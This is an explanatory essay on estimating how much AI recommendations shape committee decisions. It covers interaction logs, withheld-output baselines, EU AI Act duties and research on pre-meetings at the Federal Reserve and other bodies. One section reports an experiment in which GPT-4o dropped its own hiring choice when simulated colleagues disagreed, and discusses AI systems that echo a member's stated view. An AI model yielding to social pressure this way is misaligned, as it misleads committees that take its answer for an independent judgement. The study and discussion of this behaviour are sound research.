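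If members may have seen the recommendations elsewhere, for instance on a printed list, the AI system could also have caused the 30 matches among the unopened cases, which raises the upper limit to 78.

Comparing the two agreement rates does not reliably narrow the range, because members choose which recommendations to open. The difference of five percentage points corresponds to three of the 60 opened cases. That estimate is too low if members mainly open recommendations for difficult applicants, on whom they would otherwise have agreed with the AI system less often. It is too high if they mainly open recommendations that they expect to confirm their view.

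Withheld outputs provide a better baseline. Suppose the panel also decided some cases with withheld recommendations, and its decisions matched 70% of these. On that basis, 42 of the 60 opened cases would have matched anyway:

48 − 0.70 × 60 = 6

The AI system shifted a net six decisions towards its recommendations if three assumptions hold. The first is that the panel, unaided, would have matched the recommendation as often in the opened cases as in the withheld ones. The second is that nobody learnt of the withheld recommendations. The third is that seeing recommendations for some applicants did not change how the panel judged the others. The talk about forecasts may have caused such a change on Pennsylvania's parole board.

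There is reason to doubt the first assumption. If the log is complete, the panel matched 30 of the 40 unopened recommendations, or 75%, unaided. If the withheld cases represent all 100 decisions, the panel would have matched 70 unaided. That leaves 40 unaided matches among the opened cases, so the net change is eight rather than six. If the log is incomplete, we would expect the panel to have matched 28 of the 40 unopened recommendations unaided, and the two extra matches may be influence that the log missed. Adding those two to the six also gives eight, which is the 78 actual matches minus the 70 expected ones. An organisation that withholds outputs at random can therefore estimate their overall influence without a log of openings.

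Even if the estimate of six is right, it is a net figure that excludes changes that cancel out. Of the 60 opened cases, 42 would have matched the AI system's recommendation unaided and 18 would not. The system may have moved six of the 18 towards its recommendation and changed nothing else, or it may have moved all 18 towards it and 12 of the 42 away, so the total number of changed decisions could be anything from 6 to 30. The net change is also uncertain because of chance. If the 70% comes from 100 withheld cases, the plausible range is about −2 to 14.

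### AI use outside the log

The upper limit of 48 depends on a complete log, which few committees are likely to have. A member who asks a chatbot about an applicant on her own phone leaves no trace in the panel's software. The chatbot's provider may keep a record, but the panel's organisation would normally have no access to it.

Even with access, it could be hard to tell who wrote what. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) follows chatbot users over time, partly through WildChat, a public collection of conversations. It links WildChat conversations by a scrambled version of the user's IP address, which identifies an internet connection. This probably misses some conversations when people change device or network, and may merge people who share an address. In a committee, a member who uses a laptop at work and a phone on the train could easily look like two people, and five members on the meeting room's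 Wi-Fi could look like one.

Interaction logs miss panel members who read a printed copy of an output or hear about it from someone else. If the panel's secretary opens the ranking once and prints five copies, the log records only one opening, by someone who has no vote. An analyst who relied on the log would place the members who read or heard about the output in the group that never saw it. If the output moved their votes towards its recommendation, agreement would rise in the group meant to show how people vote without it, and the estimated influence would be too small.

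The log can also suggest influence where there was none. It may show that a member queried the AI system before voting, but she may have made up her mind when she first read the CV. The prompt is sometimes evidence of this. A member who asks for three polite reasons not to interview an applicant has probably already decided. "Assess this applicant" is less informative, since people who have decided also ask for second opinions.

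### When the AI system echoes the member

Another problem is that the AI system may adopt a view that the member reveals in the prompt. *Who Has the Final Say?* (Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a hiring task with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each run, the model compared two of four candidates for a job as a long-haul pilot and chose the better suited one. The researchers then told it that a simulated partner, or all eight other members of a simulated group, agreed or disagreed with its choice. The model then made its final choice and rated its certainty from 1 to 5. Each row below covers about 1,100 to 1,200 runs.

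| What GPT-4o heard after its first answer | Changed its choice | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No other opinion | 1.3% | 3.89 |
| One partner agreed | 0% | 4.03 |
| One partner disagreed | 40.2% | 3.58 |
| Eight members agreed | 0.1% | 4.70 |
| Eight members disagreed | 99.9% | 3.41 |

The model abandoned even a candidate it otherwise chose almost every time, Profile C. Without other opinions, it chose C in at least 99% of the comparisons that included C. Against eight opponents, it kept its first choice in only one of 1,135 runs, so it presumably abandoned C hundreds of times.

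Arlinghaus and colleagues think the model gave way to a single partner mainly because its training had made it agreeable. They base this partly on a questionnaire in which GPT-4o rated its own reasons, which is weak evidence because a language model's account of its reasons may have little to do with what produced its answer. The model also rated social pressure at only 1.66 out of 5. Doubts about the explanation don't change the finding that the model changed its choices.

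The experiments tested only GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, and other models may switch to the opposing view more or less often. GPT-4o also received that view only after it had answered. The experiments didn't test what happens when a member gives an opinion first, as in "I think we should reject her, do you agree?", though it would be surprising if this had no effect.

Suppose an AI system would independently agree with a member about 60% of applicants, and gives way on 40% of the rest once she states her view. They will agree on 76%:

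0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.76

The log would show a consultation before each vote and a high agreement rate, even though the member hasn't changed her mind about any applicant. The extra 16 percentage points of agreement come from her influence on the AI system.

An AI answer that merely repeats one panel member's opinion can still influence the rest of the panel. The member may report that the AI system agrees with her, and her colleagues may take this for an independent second opinion. GPT-4o's certainty was highest when everyone agreed with it, so such an answer could sound particularly convincing.

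A log that contains full prompts helps to detect echoes. An analyst can delete the member's view from prompts that disclose one and run them again. If the answers change, the member probably steered the original ones. The analyst would need to run each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* uses replays to study how chatbots search the web, and warns that they may not capture everything that happens in a real conversation. The provider may also have replaced the model since the original conversation. Arlinghaus and colleagues recommend asking the AI system for its assessment before it sees any human opinion, which would also make the log easier to interpret.

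### Matching AI drafts with final decisions

If the log contains an AI draft of a decision letter, researchers can measure how much of the draft survives in the final version. This shows how much of the wording came from the AI system, but not whether the decision did. A panel may agree to reject an applicant before asking an AI system to write the letter. Nearly every sentence will match, although the AI system had no influence on the decision. Another panel may adopt the AI system's verdict but explain it in its own words, so that little of the draft survives.

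Small edits can matter more than large ones. Suppose the panel changes the last sentence of a 100-word draft from "We recommend an interview" to "We do not recommend an interview". The edit reverses the decision but keeps all 100 words of the draft in their original order.

Letters also resemble one another because organisations use stock phrases. To allow for this, researchers can compare final letters with drafts withheld from the panel. If letters share 35% of their phrases with drafts the panel saw and 25% with comparable withheld drafts, seeing the draft accounts for only about ten percentage points of the overlap.

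Unusual details are better evidence of copying. If the AI's draft credits the applicant with a degree he doesn't have, and the final letter repeats the mistake, somebody almost certainly took it from the draft. The repeated mistake also suggests that nobody checked the claim. But the panel may have had other reasons that would have led it to the same decision without the invented degree.

Matching text against a known draft is more reliable than using a detector, like the one researchers ran on conference reviews, because a detector can only estimate whether AI was involved at all. But a change in text doesn't necessarily mean a change in judgement, as the trial of AI suggestions at the same conference showed.

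### What logs can rule out

Despite these gaps, logs can settle some questions that members' memories can't, because they show when an output became available to somebody. If the panel votes at 10:40 and nobody opens the recommendation until 11:15, that opening can't have influenced the vote. If ten of the 48 matching decisions in the example were made before anyone opened the corresponding recommendation, and the log is otherwise complete, then the panel changed at most 38 decisions to match, rather than at most 48.

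Logs can also show hasty approval. A member who approves 30 recommendations in four minutes spends an average of eight seconds on each, which is not enough to read an application. She may have studied the files on paper the day before, so an investigator should ask. If she didn't, she was probably relying on the AI system, perhaps too much in some cases. Long viewing times are less informative, because a page can stay open during lunch, and members who know that someone checks the log may leave it open deliberately.

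Finally, logs can disprove a claim that committee members reviewed an AI output. Suppose an organisation assures a rejected applicant that all five members examined the AI system's reasons. If only one member opened the page showing those reasons and nobody circulated a copy, the assurance is false. But if all five opened it, that wouldn't prove they had examined the reasons. Logs are therefore more useful for challenging an account of what happened than for confirming it.

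### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but the logs aren't designed to measure influence. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists their purposes as identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it to monitor its operation.

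The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. It sets no such list for hiring tools, and technical notes by the aai-institute point out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A provider could plausibly comply without recording whether any panel member opened a recommendation.

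Organisations that use a high-risk AI system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Six months is short for a study of hiring, since it may take a year or more to see whether an appointment worked out. The duty is also unlikely to cover a committee member's personal chatbot account, which the organisation normally doesn't control.

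Article 14 requires a system's design to let its human overseers understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output automatically. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows that a separate check by two people is compulsory only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions. The article doesn't require a panel to record its discussion or to show what it would have decided without the output.

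The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns organisations not to treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It expects evidence such as a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. With such records, an investigator could find out who could have overruled a recommendation, which would help them decide whom to ask about it.

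None of these duties applies yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them but left the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. That date would cover hiring panels, but grant panels and company boards don't obviously belong to any of the listed areas. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

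The EU AI Act, as published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the duties for such systems begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If an exempt system is intended for public authorities, its providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A city council that already uses AI to rank job applicants could therefore go almost four years before the Act requires it to keep a log.

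## Why discussion moves off the record

Recording the meeting as well could fill the gaps in a log, because a full transcript would show who repeated an AI output, who objected to it and who gave way. But members who know that outsiders will read the transcript may have their real discussions elsewhere. Economists developed a theory of this well before committees had chatbots, and most of the evidence comes from the committee that sets US interest rates.

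### Why experts hide disagreement

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models a committee of three experts deciding whether to approve a change. Each expert forms a private view for or against. Competent experts are always right and incompetent ones do no better than a coin toss, but nobody knows which kind of expert they are. All three want the right decision, but they also want the public to think them competent. The public never learns whether the decision was right, so it can judge them only by what they say and decide.

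Competent experts always agree in this model, so any disagreement means that at least one of them is incompetent. Suppose the public starts by giving each expert a 50% chance of being competent and then hears all three views. The model's formulas give these results:

| What the public hears | Chance that the expert is competent |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 64% |
| The expert is in a majority of two | 50% |
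| The expert disagrees with the other two | 17% |

If everyone has to speak in public, each expert does best by being honest, because the others are more likely than not to share their view. The committee then makes the best decision that its information allows. But the experts can improve their reputations by comparing views over lunch first, agreeing on a decision and all arguing for it in the formal meeting. If the public takes this for a real debate, it will rate each expert at 64% every time, whereas an honest debate would leave them at 50% on average.

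The gain lasts only until the public expects pre-meetings. After that, a united front reveals little about whether the experts agreed, and the public's estimate returns to 50% on average. An expert who disagreed publicly would still look bad, though, so the experts can't easily return to open debate. The theory therefore predicts that publishing transcripts will reduce recorded disagreement and move the real discussion elsewhere.

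Concern for reputation can also distort the decision. Suppose the change is worth making only if all three experts favour it. In a closed meeting, approval implies that they agreed, and the public puts each expert's reputation at 64% after an approval and 46% after a rejection. Experts who care enough about this gap will sometimes approve a change that only two of them favour. An open debate removes this incentive because the public knows every expert's view before the vote, but a pre-meeting restores it.

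Swank and Visser (2007), in *Is Transparency to no avail?*, extend the model to larger committees whose members care about their reputations to different degrees. They point out that members must still keep to a private deal in the formal meeting. Suppose members agree over lunch to approve a weak project. The member who cares least about reputation might object in public. Unless approval must be unanimous, one vote won't stop the project, but the objection shows that the committee is divided. The others then have less reputation left to protect, and enough of them may vote against the project to defeat it. Members who foresee this will avoid the worst deals. In the published version, *Is Transparency To No Avail?*, Swank and Visser (2013) conclude that transparency doesn't improve accountability but might improve the decision.

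A pre-meeting might also make the decision worse, because it has no voting rule and seniority or rhetorical skill may decide the outcome. The 2006 model also allows for a pre-meeting that leaves one member out. If two favourable views are enough to justify a change and the two insiders disagree, the outsider's view should decide. But by the time the outsider speaks, the insiders have already agreed on a common position.

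The assumption that the public never learns the right answer suits a grants panel, which can't find out how rejected projects would have gone. Swank and Visser find that when the truth does come out, members still have a reason to meet beforehand, because pooling their views makes each of them more likely to be right. But they may then disagree about what to do with the answer, which makes pre-meetings harder to sustain. The model also assumes that members are honest with one another in private. Directors with rival interests may not be honest, and might hold several pre-meetings instead of one.

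### What changed at the Federal Reserve

Twelve members vote at each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). Some are governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, and the rest are presidents of regional Reserve Banks. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes how the committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that transcripts existed. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts and, soon afterwards, to publish all future ones after five years.

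Researchers can compare discussions that members thought were private with discussions they knew would become public. Greenspan had told Congress that if it insisted on openness, he expected members to talk one to one beforehand and use the meetings merely to announce what they had agreed.

Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, tested their theory on members' opinions and votes, which the economist Ellen Meade had coded from the transcripts. They compared the four years before 1993 with the four years after, with 32 meetings in each period. The figures for Reserve Bank presidents below are the totals minus the governors' figures.

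| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions given by voting members | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Spoken disagreements with the chairman | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| – by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| – by presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| – by governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| – by presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Spoken disagreement fell much more among the governors, who could easily meet beforehand, than among the presidents, who were scattered across the country. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later wrote that Greenspan visited the governors before meetings to secure their votes. Greenspan later replaced these visits with a Board meeting the day before, where Meyer found "a much truer give-and-take" than in the FOMC itself. The presidents took no part in the Board's discussions. Meyer's account is good evidence that pre-meetings took place,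 but he arrived three years after the 1993 change, so he couldn't compare them at first hand with what governors had done before it.

The theory doesn't easily explain the votes. The Fed published votes throughout, so publishing the transcripts gave members no new reason to hide a dissenting vote, yet dissenting votes fell even more than spoken disagreements. More pre-meetings could have reduced both, but so could a change in the committee's membership or in the questions it faced. Swank and colleagues argue that policy decisions hadn't become easier, because the committee departed from the course signalled at its previous meeting eight times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. These numbers are small, and members can agree even when the economy is unsettled.

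They also report that fewer members voiced disagreement and then voted with the chairman, 16 in the later period compared with 27 in the earlier one. They take this as a sign that members' votes had become more consistent with what they said. But as a share of spoken disagreements, these cases went from 56% to 59%, so a member who objected aloud was about as likely to vote with the chairman as before. The more cautious reading is that the number fell because fewer members objected.

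*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) was the first study of the episode. At these meetings, Greenspan presented his proposal before asking for the others' views. Meade and Stasavage found that members became less likely to disagree with him aloud after 1993, even after controlling for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. In the same statistical model, the release of the transcripts had no effect on votes. This makes a general drift towards consensus a less likely explanation and suggests that other influences account for much of the fall in dissenting votes in the raw counts.

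However, they attribute the silence to members' fear that voicing doubtful ideas would make them look incompetent. Swank and colleagues reply that if members had simply been following the chairman, prepared statements should have become rarer, but they became more common. But a member may also write out a statement just to sound well prepared. The transcripts show that objections disappeared from the meeting, but not whether members had raised them the day before or never raised them at all. The difference would matter a lot for an AI forecast, because a doubt that nobody voices can't change a colleague's mind.

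### Better preparation, less conversation

A weakness of comparing the years before and after 1993 is that the economy changed too, and with it what members had to discuss. *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) outlines a way around this, which is to compare the transcripts with the short summaries that the Fed published soon after each meeting throughout the period. Hansen and colleagues instead compared newer members with experienced colleagues at the same meetings. They expected newer members to care more about their reputations, since outsiders know less about them, and checked whether their behaviour changed more. This comparison cancels out anything that affected everyone equally, such as a recession.

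They measured how members spoke with word counts and a topic model, an algorithm that finds recurring themes in text and estimates how much of each statement belongs to each theme. Overall, meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers. Newer members responded differently in the two parts of the meeting. In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, the newer members used more figures and covered more topics. In the discussion of what to do about interest rates, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

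The first response looks like discipline, with members preparing more because outsiders would see the result. The second looks like conformity. To compare the two, Hansen and colleagues scored members as more influential when colleagues, especially influential ones, later spoke about the same topics. Newer members gained influence after 1993, particularly over what Greenspan talked about. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

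That counts against the idea that publication only stifles debate. But the score tracks topics, and Greenspan could take up a newcomer's topic without changing his mind about interest rates. The comparison would also miss much of what the pre-meeting theory predicts. If the whole Board, new and experienced governors alike, moved its real debate to the day before, the comparison would cancel out that change, just as it cancels out the effects of recessions.

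### A central bank that disagrees in public

In June 2007, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, began naming speakers in its minutes, which appeared about ten days after each meeting. *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee* (Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) compares 59 meetings before the change with 66 after it. Members later put more effort into explaining their views, referred more often to what they had said before and interacted less. The number of separate contributions fell from about 18 per meeting to 14, although the style of the minutes also changed.

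The board does most of its thinking before the formal meeting. Staff and board members discuss the forecasts over several weeks, and a confidential survey of current and former members found that they very rarely changed their minds at the final meeting. Apel and colleagues deny that the board holds a secret meeting to agree on the outcome. The board does not seek or expect unanimity, and members who lose the vote can defend their position in public once the minutes are published.

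This doesn't fit well with the theory that experts talk privately to hide their disagreements. The Riksbank's members talk beforehand because they work in the same building and have a long report to prepare, and they disagree openly afterwards. The FOMC has also become less united recently. In September 2024, a governor cast the first dissenting vote by a governor since 2005, and in 2025 such votes reached their highest level since the late 1990s. How much disagreement a committee hides evidently depends on whether its members think disagreement looks bad.

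The Swedish routine makes AI influence as hard to study as secret meetings would. If the staff's first draft contained an AI forecast, members might accept or reject it weeks before the vote. The minutes of the final meeting might then record six carefully argued positions without mentioning the forecast.

### Closed sessions and thin minutes

Company boards now have AI tools that could capture their discussions in full, but lawyers are advising caution. Legal advice that Mondaq published in 2026 recommends that directors switch off AI transcription and summaries during executive sessions, the closed part of a board meeting. It also warns against using these tools for litigation strategy, regulatory matters and personnel decisions. The main worry is that a court could order the company to hand over the transcript. The company might also lose the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice if an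 outside provider has access, and the software may mishear people or pick up side conversations.

This is advice, and it doesn't show how many boards follow it. The motive also differs from the theory's, since directors would be avoiding lawsuits more than protecting a reputation for competence. If boards comply, the effect on the record will be much the same. It will have gaps in the most sensitive discussions, including the choice of a chief executive, where a researcher might particularly want to know whether an AI assessment mattered.

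The behavior of public bodies is better documented. Swank and Visser cite research by Alasdair Roberts on British, Canadian and other authorities that had to comply with openness laws. Some formally challenged the requirements, some changed how they kept records, and some stopped creating records.

In December 2024, the European Commission decided that about 1,500 of its officials should publish minutes of their meetings with lobbyists. The Good Lobby (2025), a campaign group, relays an investigation by the news outlet Follow the Money, which found that some published minutes contained only a bland reference to "current affairs" or a paragraph of 25 words, while the Commission kept more detailed minutes confidential. These examples show that a duty to publish minutes doesn't guarantee that the minutes contain much, though critics presumably picked the worst ones and the meetings weren't committee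 deliberations. A researcher who finds such sparse minutes should ask whether a fuller version exists.

### Why the direction of the error is unknown

An incomplete record often makes AI look less influential than it is. For example, a member might retell a chatbot's objection over dinner as her own opinion, while the minutes record only that the panel rejected the application.

The record can also overstate an AI output's influence. Suppose a grants panel receives a high official AI score for an application. At dinner, the members dismiss the score as useless and decide to fund the project because two of them know the applicant's earlier work. The score has no influence on their decision, but they cite it as a convenient justification, and the minutes record that the panel "noted the score and agreed with it".

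Take a panel with 100 decisions, of which the record suggests that AI changed 20. If off-record discussion had cancelled the AI's influence in some of these, and carried AI influence into some of the other 80, the true number would be:

changed decisions = 20 − cancelled + hidden

If 12 were cancelled and four hidden, the AI output changed 12 decisions, but if four were cancelled and 12 hidden, it changed 28. The record doesn't show which is correct, so an analyst can't treat the 20 as a minimum or a maximum. Reading more minutes won't help, because the error doesn't shrink as the number of cases grows.

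Publication may create some of the apparent endorsement. The pre-meeting models don't include AI, but they can treat a published AI forecast as one more opinion. Suppose the public thinks that the AI system, like the expert, has a 50% chance of being competent. By the same reasoning as before, an expert who agrees with the forecast rises to 60% in the public's eyes and one who disagrees falls to 33%. Members would then have a reason to side with the forecast on the record, whatever they had said about it in private. If the public instead distrusts AI and admires independent judgement, members would have a reason to play down how much they relied on the forecast.

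Recording a committee's meetings can change what its members say in them. If members learn that someone is counting how often they mention the AI score, they may discuss it outside the meeting instead. The recorded number of mentions would then fall even if the score's influence stayed the same. Comparing decisions made with and without the score avoids this problem because it doesn't require observing the discussion.

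### The case for private discussion

People sometimes talk in private to speak candidly rather than to evade scrutiny. James Madison thought that the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution succeeded partly because it met in secret, since delegates would have been less willing to give their true opinions in public. Greenspan told Congress that his committee couldn't work if members feared that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon become public. As chairman, he had his own reasons to dislike scrutiny, but the later drop in spoken disagreement partly supports his claim.

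Privacy matters most to people who are unsure of their standing. In the study by Hansen and colleagues, newer members became more cautious about interest rates once they knew that outsiders would read their words. A junior parole board member who suspects that a risk score is wrong, but can't say exactly why, may be willing to tell a colleague but not to say so on the record. Without privacy, they may not raise the objection at all. Members who don't understand the score may be just as reluctant to admit it on the record.

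People also need to be able to change their minds. Apel and colleagues discuss an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann in which people who had to write down a first estimate before receiving more information formed less accurate final beliefs. They seem to have neglected information that challenged what they had written. The effect was the same whether or not anybody else saw the first estimate. Researchers who ask members for a sealed written pre-vote could therefore make them less open to an AI output or to one another.

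Some resistance to changing one's mind may be healthy. Martin Flodén, who spent eleven years on the Riksbank's board, thinks named minutes make it harder for members to switch positions without a good reason, and suspects the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Private talk favours whoever gets invited, and it leaves rejected applicants unable to find out which arguments counted.

The Bank of England's interest-rate committee meets over two days. On the first, members debate the economy freely, and the Bank publishes no transcript. On the second, they read out prepared statements explaining their positions, and the Bank publishes a transcript eight years later. Hansen and colleagues see this as an attempt to keep the discipline of publication while limiting the pressure to conform. The arrangement would make the influence of an AI forecast harder to measure, because members would presumably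 argue about the forecast on the first day.

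## Estimating influence when the discussion is closed

Researchers who can't hear a discussion can sometimes compare members' earlier views with the committee's decision. The studies that do this, or that work with even less information, concern human members and human advisers. Applying their methods to AI is therefore an inference, and none of their figures measures how much weight a committee gives an AI output.

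### Hiring committees that record their views first

In *Committee Deliberation and Gender Differences in Influence*, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2023) studied how a large consulting company hires graduates and interns for its German-speaking branch. Three consultants (two towards the end of the study) each interview a candidate alone. Without consulting the others, each then enters a recommendation in the company's software, much like a sealed pre-vote: 1 for reject, 2 for a possible offer and 3 for an offer. The interviewers then meet and decide together, with no fixed voting rule. The researchers have no record of what anyone said in these meetings.

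The data cover 8,117 recommendations on 2,913 candidates between 2017 and 2021. About half the candidates had so little support that they almost never received an offer, and 15% had so much that they nearly always did. The outcome was open for the other 35%, for instance when a candidate had one recommendation for and one against. In these cases, the committee made an offer 56% of the time when a given interviewer had recommended one and 45% of the time when that interviewer had recommended rejection, which suggests that much depended on the meeting.

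The main regression, in simplified form, is:

alignment = β × female interviewer + controls + interview day + error

Alignment is 1 if the committee's decision matches the interviewer's recommendation and 0 if it doesn't, with "possible offer" counted as support for an offer. The coefficient β is the difference in alignment between women and men. The controls include the interviewer's experience, the candidate's background, the combination of recommendations the candidate received, how much the interviewer disagreed with the others, and how generous the interviewer was with other candidates. A separate term for each interview day accounts for days with unusually strong candidates or strict committees.

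Overall, 68% of recommendations matched the decision, but women's matched less often than men's:

| Cases | Gap between men and women, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All, without controls | 4.9 |
| All, with controls | 4.2 |
| Outcome fairly clear from the recommendations | 2.3 |
| Outcome open | 7.8 |
| One woman and two men | 5.6 |
| One woman and two men, outcome open | 9.2 |
| Two women and one man | −0.3 |

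The last figure is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a gap of about five points in either direction. Even so, the difference from committees of one woman and two men is statistically significant across all cases.

The 68% is only an agreement rate, so it has the problem of common facts, which is that people who look at the same evidence tend to reach the same conclusion even without influence. The gap between women and men largely avoids this problem. The company tried to have at least one woman interview every female candidate, but otherwise its HR department assigned candidates to interviewers more or less at random. Male and female interviewers therefore met similar candidates, and common facts should have raised alignment about equally for both.

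### Other explanations for the gap

Differences in experience don't seem to explain why women's recommendations carried less weight. Women had been interviewing for two years on average, the same as men, and about a third of each group were managers. Women gave slightly more generous recommendations (an average of 1.94, compared with 1.86), but controlling for generosity reduces the gap only from 4.6 to 4.2 points. Women also disagreed with their colleagues about as often as men did.

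It is harder to rule out that men judged candidates better. Radbruch and Schiprowski predicted each candidate's chance of an offer from school grades and CV scores, and found that men's and women's recommendations followed this prediction equally closely. This is some evidence against the idea, but the company interviews people to learn what their CVs don't show, and the test doesn't measure who was better at that. Being in a minority doesn't explain the gap by itself, since a man who sat with two women did not lose influence.

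The result depends somewhat on how the researchers classify "possible offer", which may express indecision. Without "possible offer" recommendations, the overall gap falls from 4.2 to 2.6 points. In the open cases, however, the gap is about 8.5 points, so the finding holds where discussion could matter most.

Radbruch and Schiprowski conclude that men and women probably behaved differently in the meeting. Women may have defended their views less, or men may have been less willing to revise theirs, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Gender Bias in Opinion Aggregation*, Mengel (2021) varied how much participants could deliberate before rating other people's work and found that deliberation increased gender bias. Randomizing the speaking order did not reduce it.

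The method needs a lot of data. Among men with at least 15 recommendations, individual alignment rates had a standard deviation of nine percentage points, but only three after a correction for chance, so a company that ranked its interviewers by alignment rate would mostly be measuring luck. The 4.2-point gap has a standard error of about one point. A three-member panel with 100 cases would produce 300 first ballots and a standard error of roughly five points, which is too large to detect a gap of this size.

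### A court and its adviser

The judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union deliberate in secret. In some cases, a legal adviser called an Advocate General first delivers an opinion recommending a decision. The judges don't have to follow it, and the Advocate General takes no part in their deliberations. In these respects, the opinion resembles an AI recommendation in a committee's papers.

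Earlier researchers mostly counted agreement. One found that the Court had followed the Advocate General's opinion in 88% of cases over six months in 1996. *An Econometric Analysis of the Influence of the Advocate General* (Arrebola, Mauricio and Jiménez Portilla, 2016) tried to go further, using 285 cases from 1994 to 2014 in which a government, an EU institution or another claimant asked the Court to annul an EU legal act. These cases are convenient because both the Advocate General and the Court have to say whether to annul the act.

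The paper used a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, and controlled for the type of claimant, the individual Advocate General, the size of the panel of judges, the subject and the type of legal act. The Court was 67 percentage points more likely to annul an act when the Advocate General had recommended annulment. The paper's wording is "67 per cent more likely", but the figure is the difference between two probabilities.

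There are no first ballots from the judges, so the estimate has to rely on controls. Reading the 67 points as influence means assuming that cases with the same controls would have gone the same way without the opinion, whatever the Advocate General had recommended. That is a strong assumption, because the judges and the Advocate General read the same file and know the same law. Arrebola and colleagues recognise that clear law can lead both to the same answer, and they use panel size and subject as rough indicators of clarity.

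A calculation shows how large a gap common facts can create. Suppose 350 of 1,000 acts deserve annulment, and the Advocate General and the Court each reach the right answer 90% of the time. Suppose also that the Court never reads the opinion, so their mistakes are independent.

| Advocate General's recommendation | Cases | Court annuls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annul | 380 | 290 | 76% |
| Don't annul | 620 | 90 | 15% |

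The gap is 62 points even though the opinion has no influence. If the Advocate General and the Court were each right 92% of the time, the gap would be nearly 69 points, slightly more than the 67 estimated for the real Court. That estimate is therefore compatible with anything from very little influence to a great deal, though it would be surprising if Advocates General had none.

Arrebola and colleagues note that their average estimate stays at around 67 points as they add controls, and infer that these controls hide no bias. This stability is less reassuring than it looks because the controls leave out the strength of the claimant's argument, which is the most obvious reason for an adviser and a court to agree.

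They also consider an experiment in which two groups of judges would decide the same case and only one group would see the opinion. They reject it as unfeasible, partly because the judges would have to believe that they alone were deciding the case. A committee that uses AI can approximate this experiment without a second panel by withholding some of the AI's outputs.

### The chair's weight in US monetary policy

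Researchers can eventually read records of the Federal Open Market Committee's formal meetings, so only the talk beforehand is closed to them. In *Majority Rule, Consensus Building, and the Power of the Chairman*, Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2004) recorded the interest rate each member wanted at meetings between 1970 and 1978, when Arthur Burns was chairman. Their book, *Committee Decisions on Monetary Policy* (2005), adds data from Alan Greenspan's committee between 1987 and 1996.

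Such data make it possible to estimate how far the committee's decision moves with each person's preference. A simple version of the calculation is:

chosen rate = w × chair's preferred rate + (1 − w) × others' average preferred rate

If the chair wants 5%, the others want 5.5% on average and the committee chooses 5.1%, then the chair's weight, w, is 0.8. One meeting is weak evidence, so researchers estimate the weight from many. Chappell and colleagues found that Burns had a disproportionate influence on policy. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the final decision moves almost one for one with the change the chair prefers, and much less with anybody else's preference.

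The calculation treats stated preferences as if members had formed them independently, but a chair who wants to win has good reason to find out first what the others will accept. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, argue that the committee always adopts the chair's proposal because the chair designs it to pass. In their model, the chair makes the initial proposal but cannot stray far from the median member's view. Gary Richardson, a former official historian of the Federal Reserve, similarly suggested to the US radio station KSMU (2026) that chairs sound out their colleagues in the weeks or months before a vote and change their own policy to win a consensus.

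Suppose the chair privately wants 5.5%, learns that most members will accept no more than 5.25%, and proposes 5.25%. The committee adopts the proposal unchanged. From the record, the chair would appear to have gotten what he wanted, even though the members had moved him. Likewise, if an AI system echoes a member's opinion, the system will appear to have influenced the member.

Estimates of influence can also be too low. When Burns gave his recommendation early in the meeting, members' stated rates were closer to his. This is consistent with his having persuaded them, in which case their stated preferences already reflected some of his influence. A calculation that treats those preferences as independent would understate that influence.

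### When only the votes survive

Many committees keep no record of members' first opinions, and a researcher has only the final votes. These usually fit several accounts of the discussion. Suppose a panel of three judges always votes unanimously, and each judge would have reached the right answer 75% of the time without talking to the others. If their views were independent, a simple majority vote without discussion would be right in 84% of cases:

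0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

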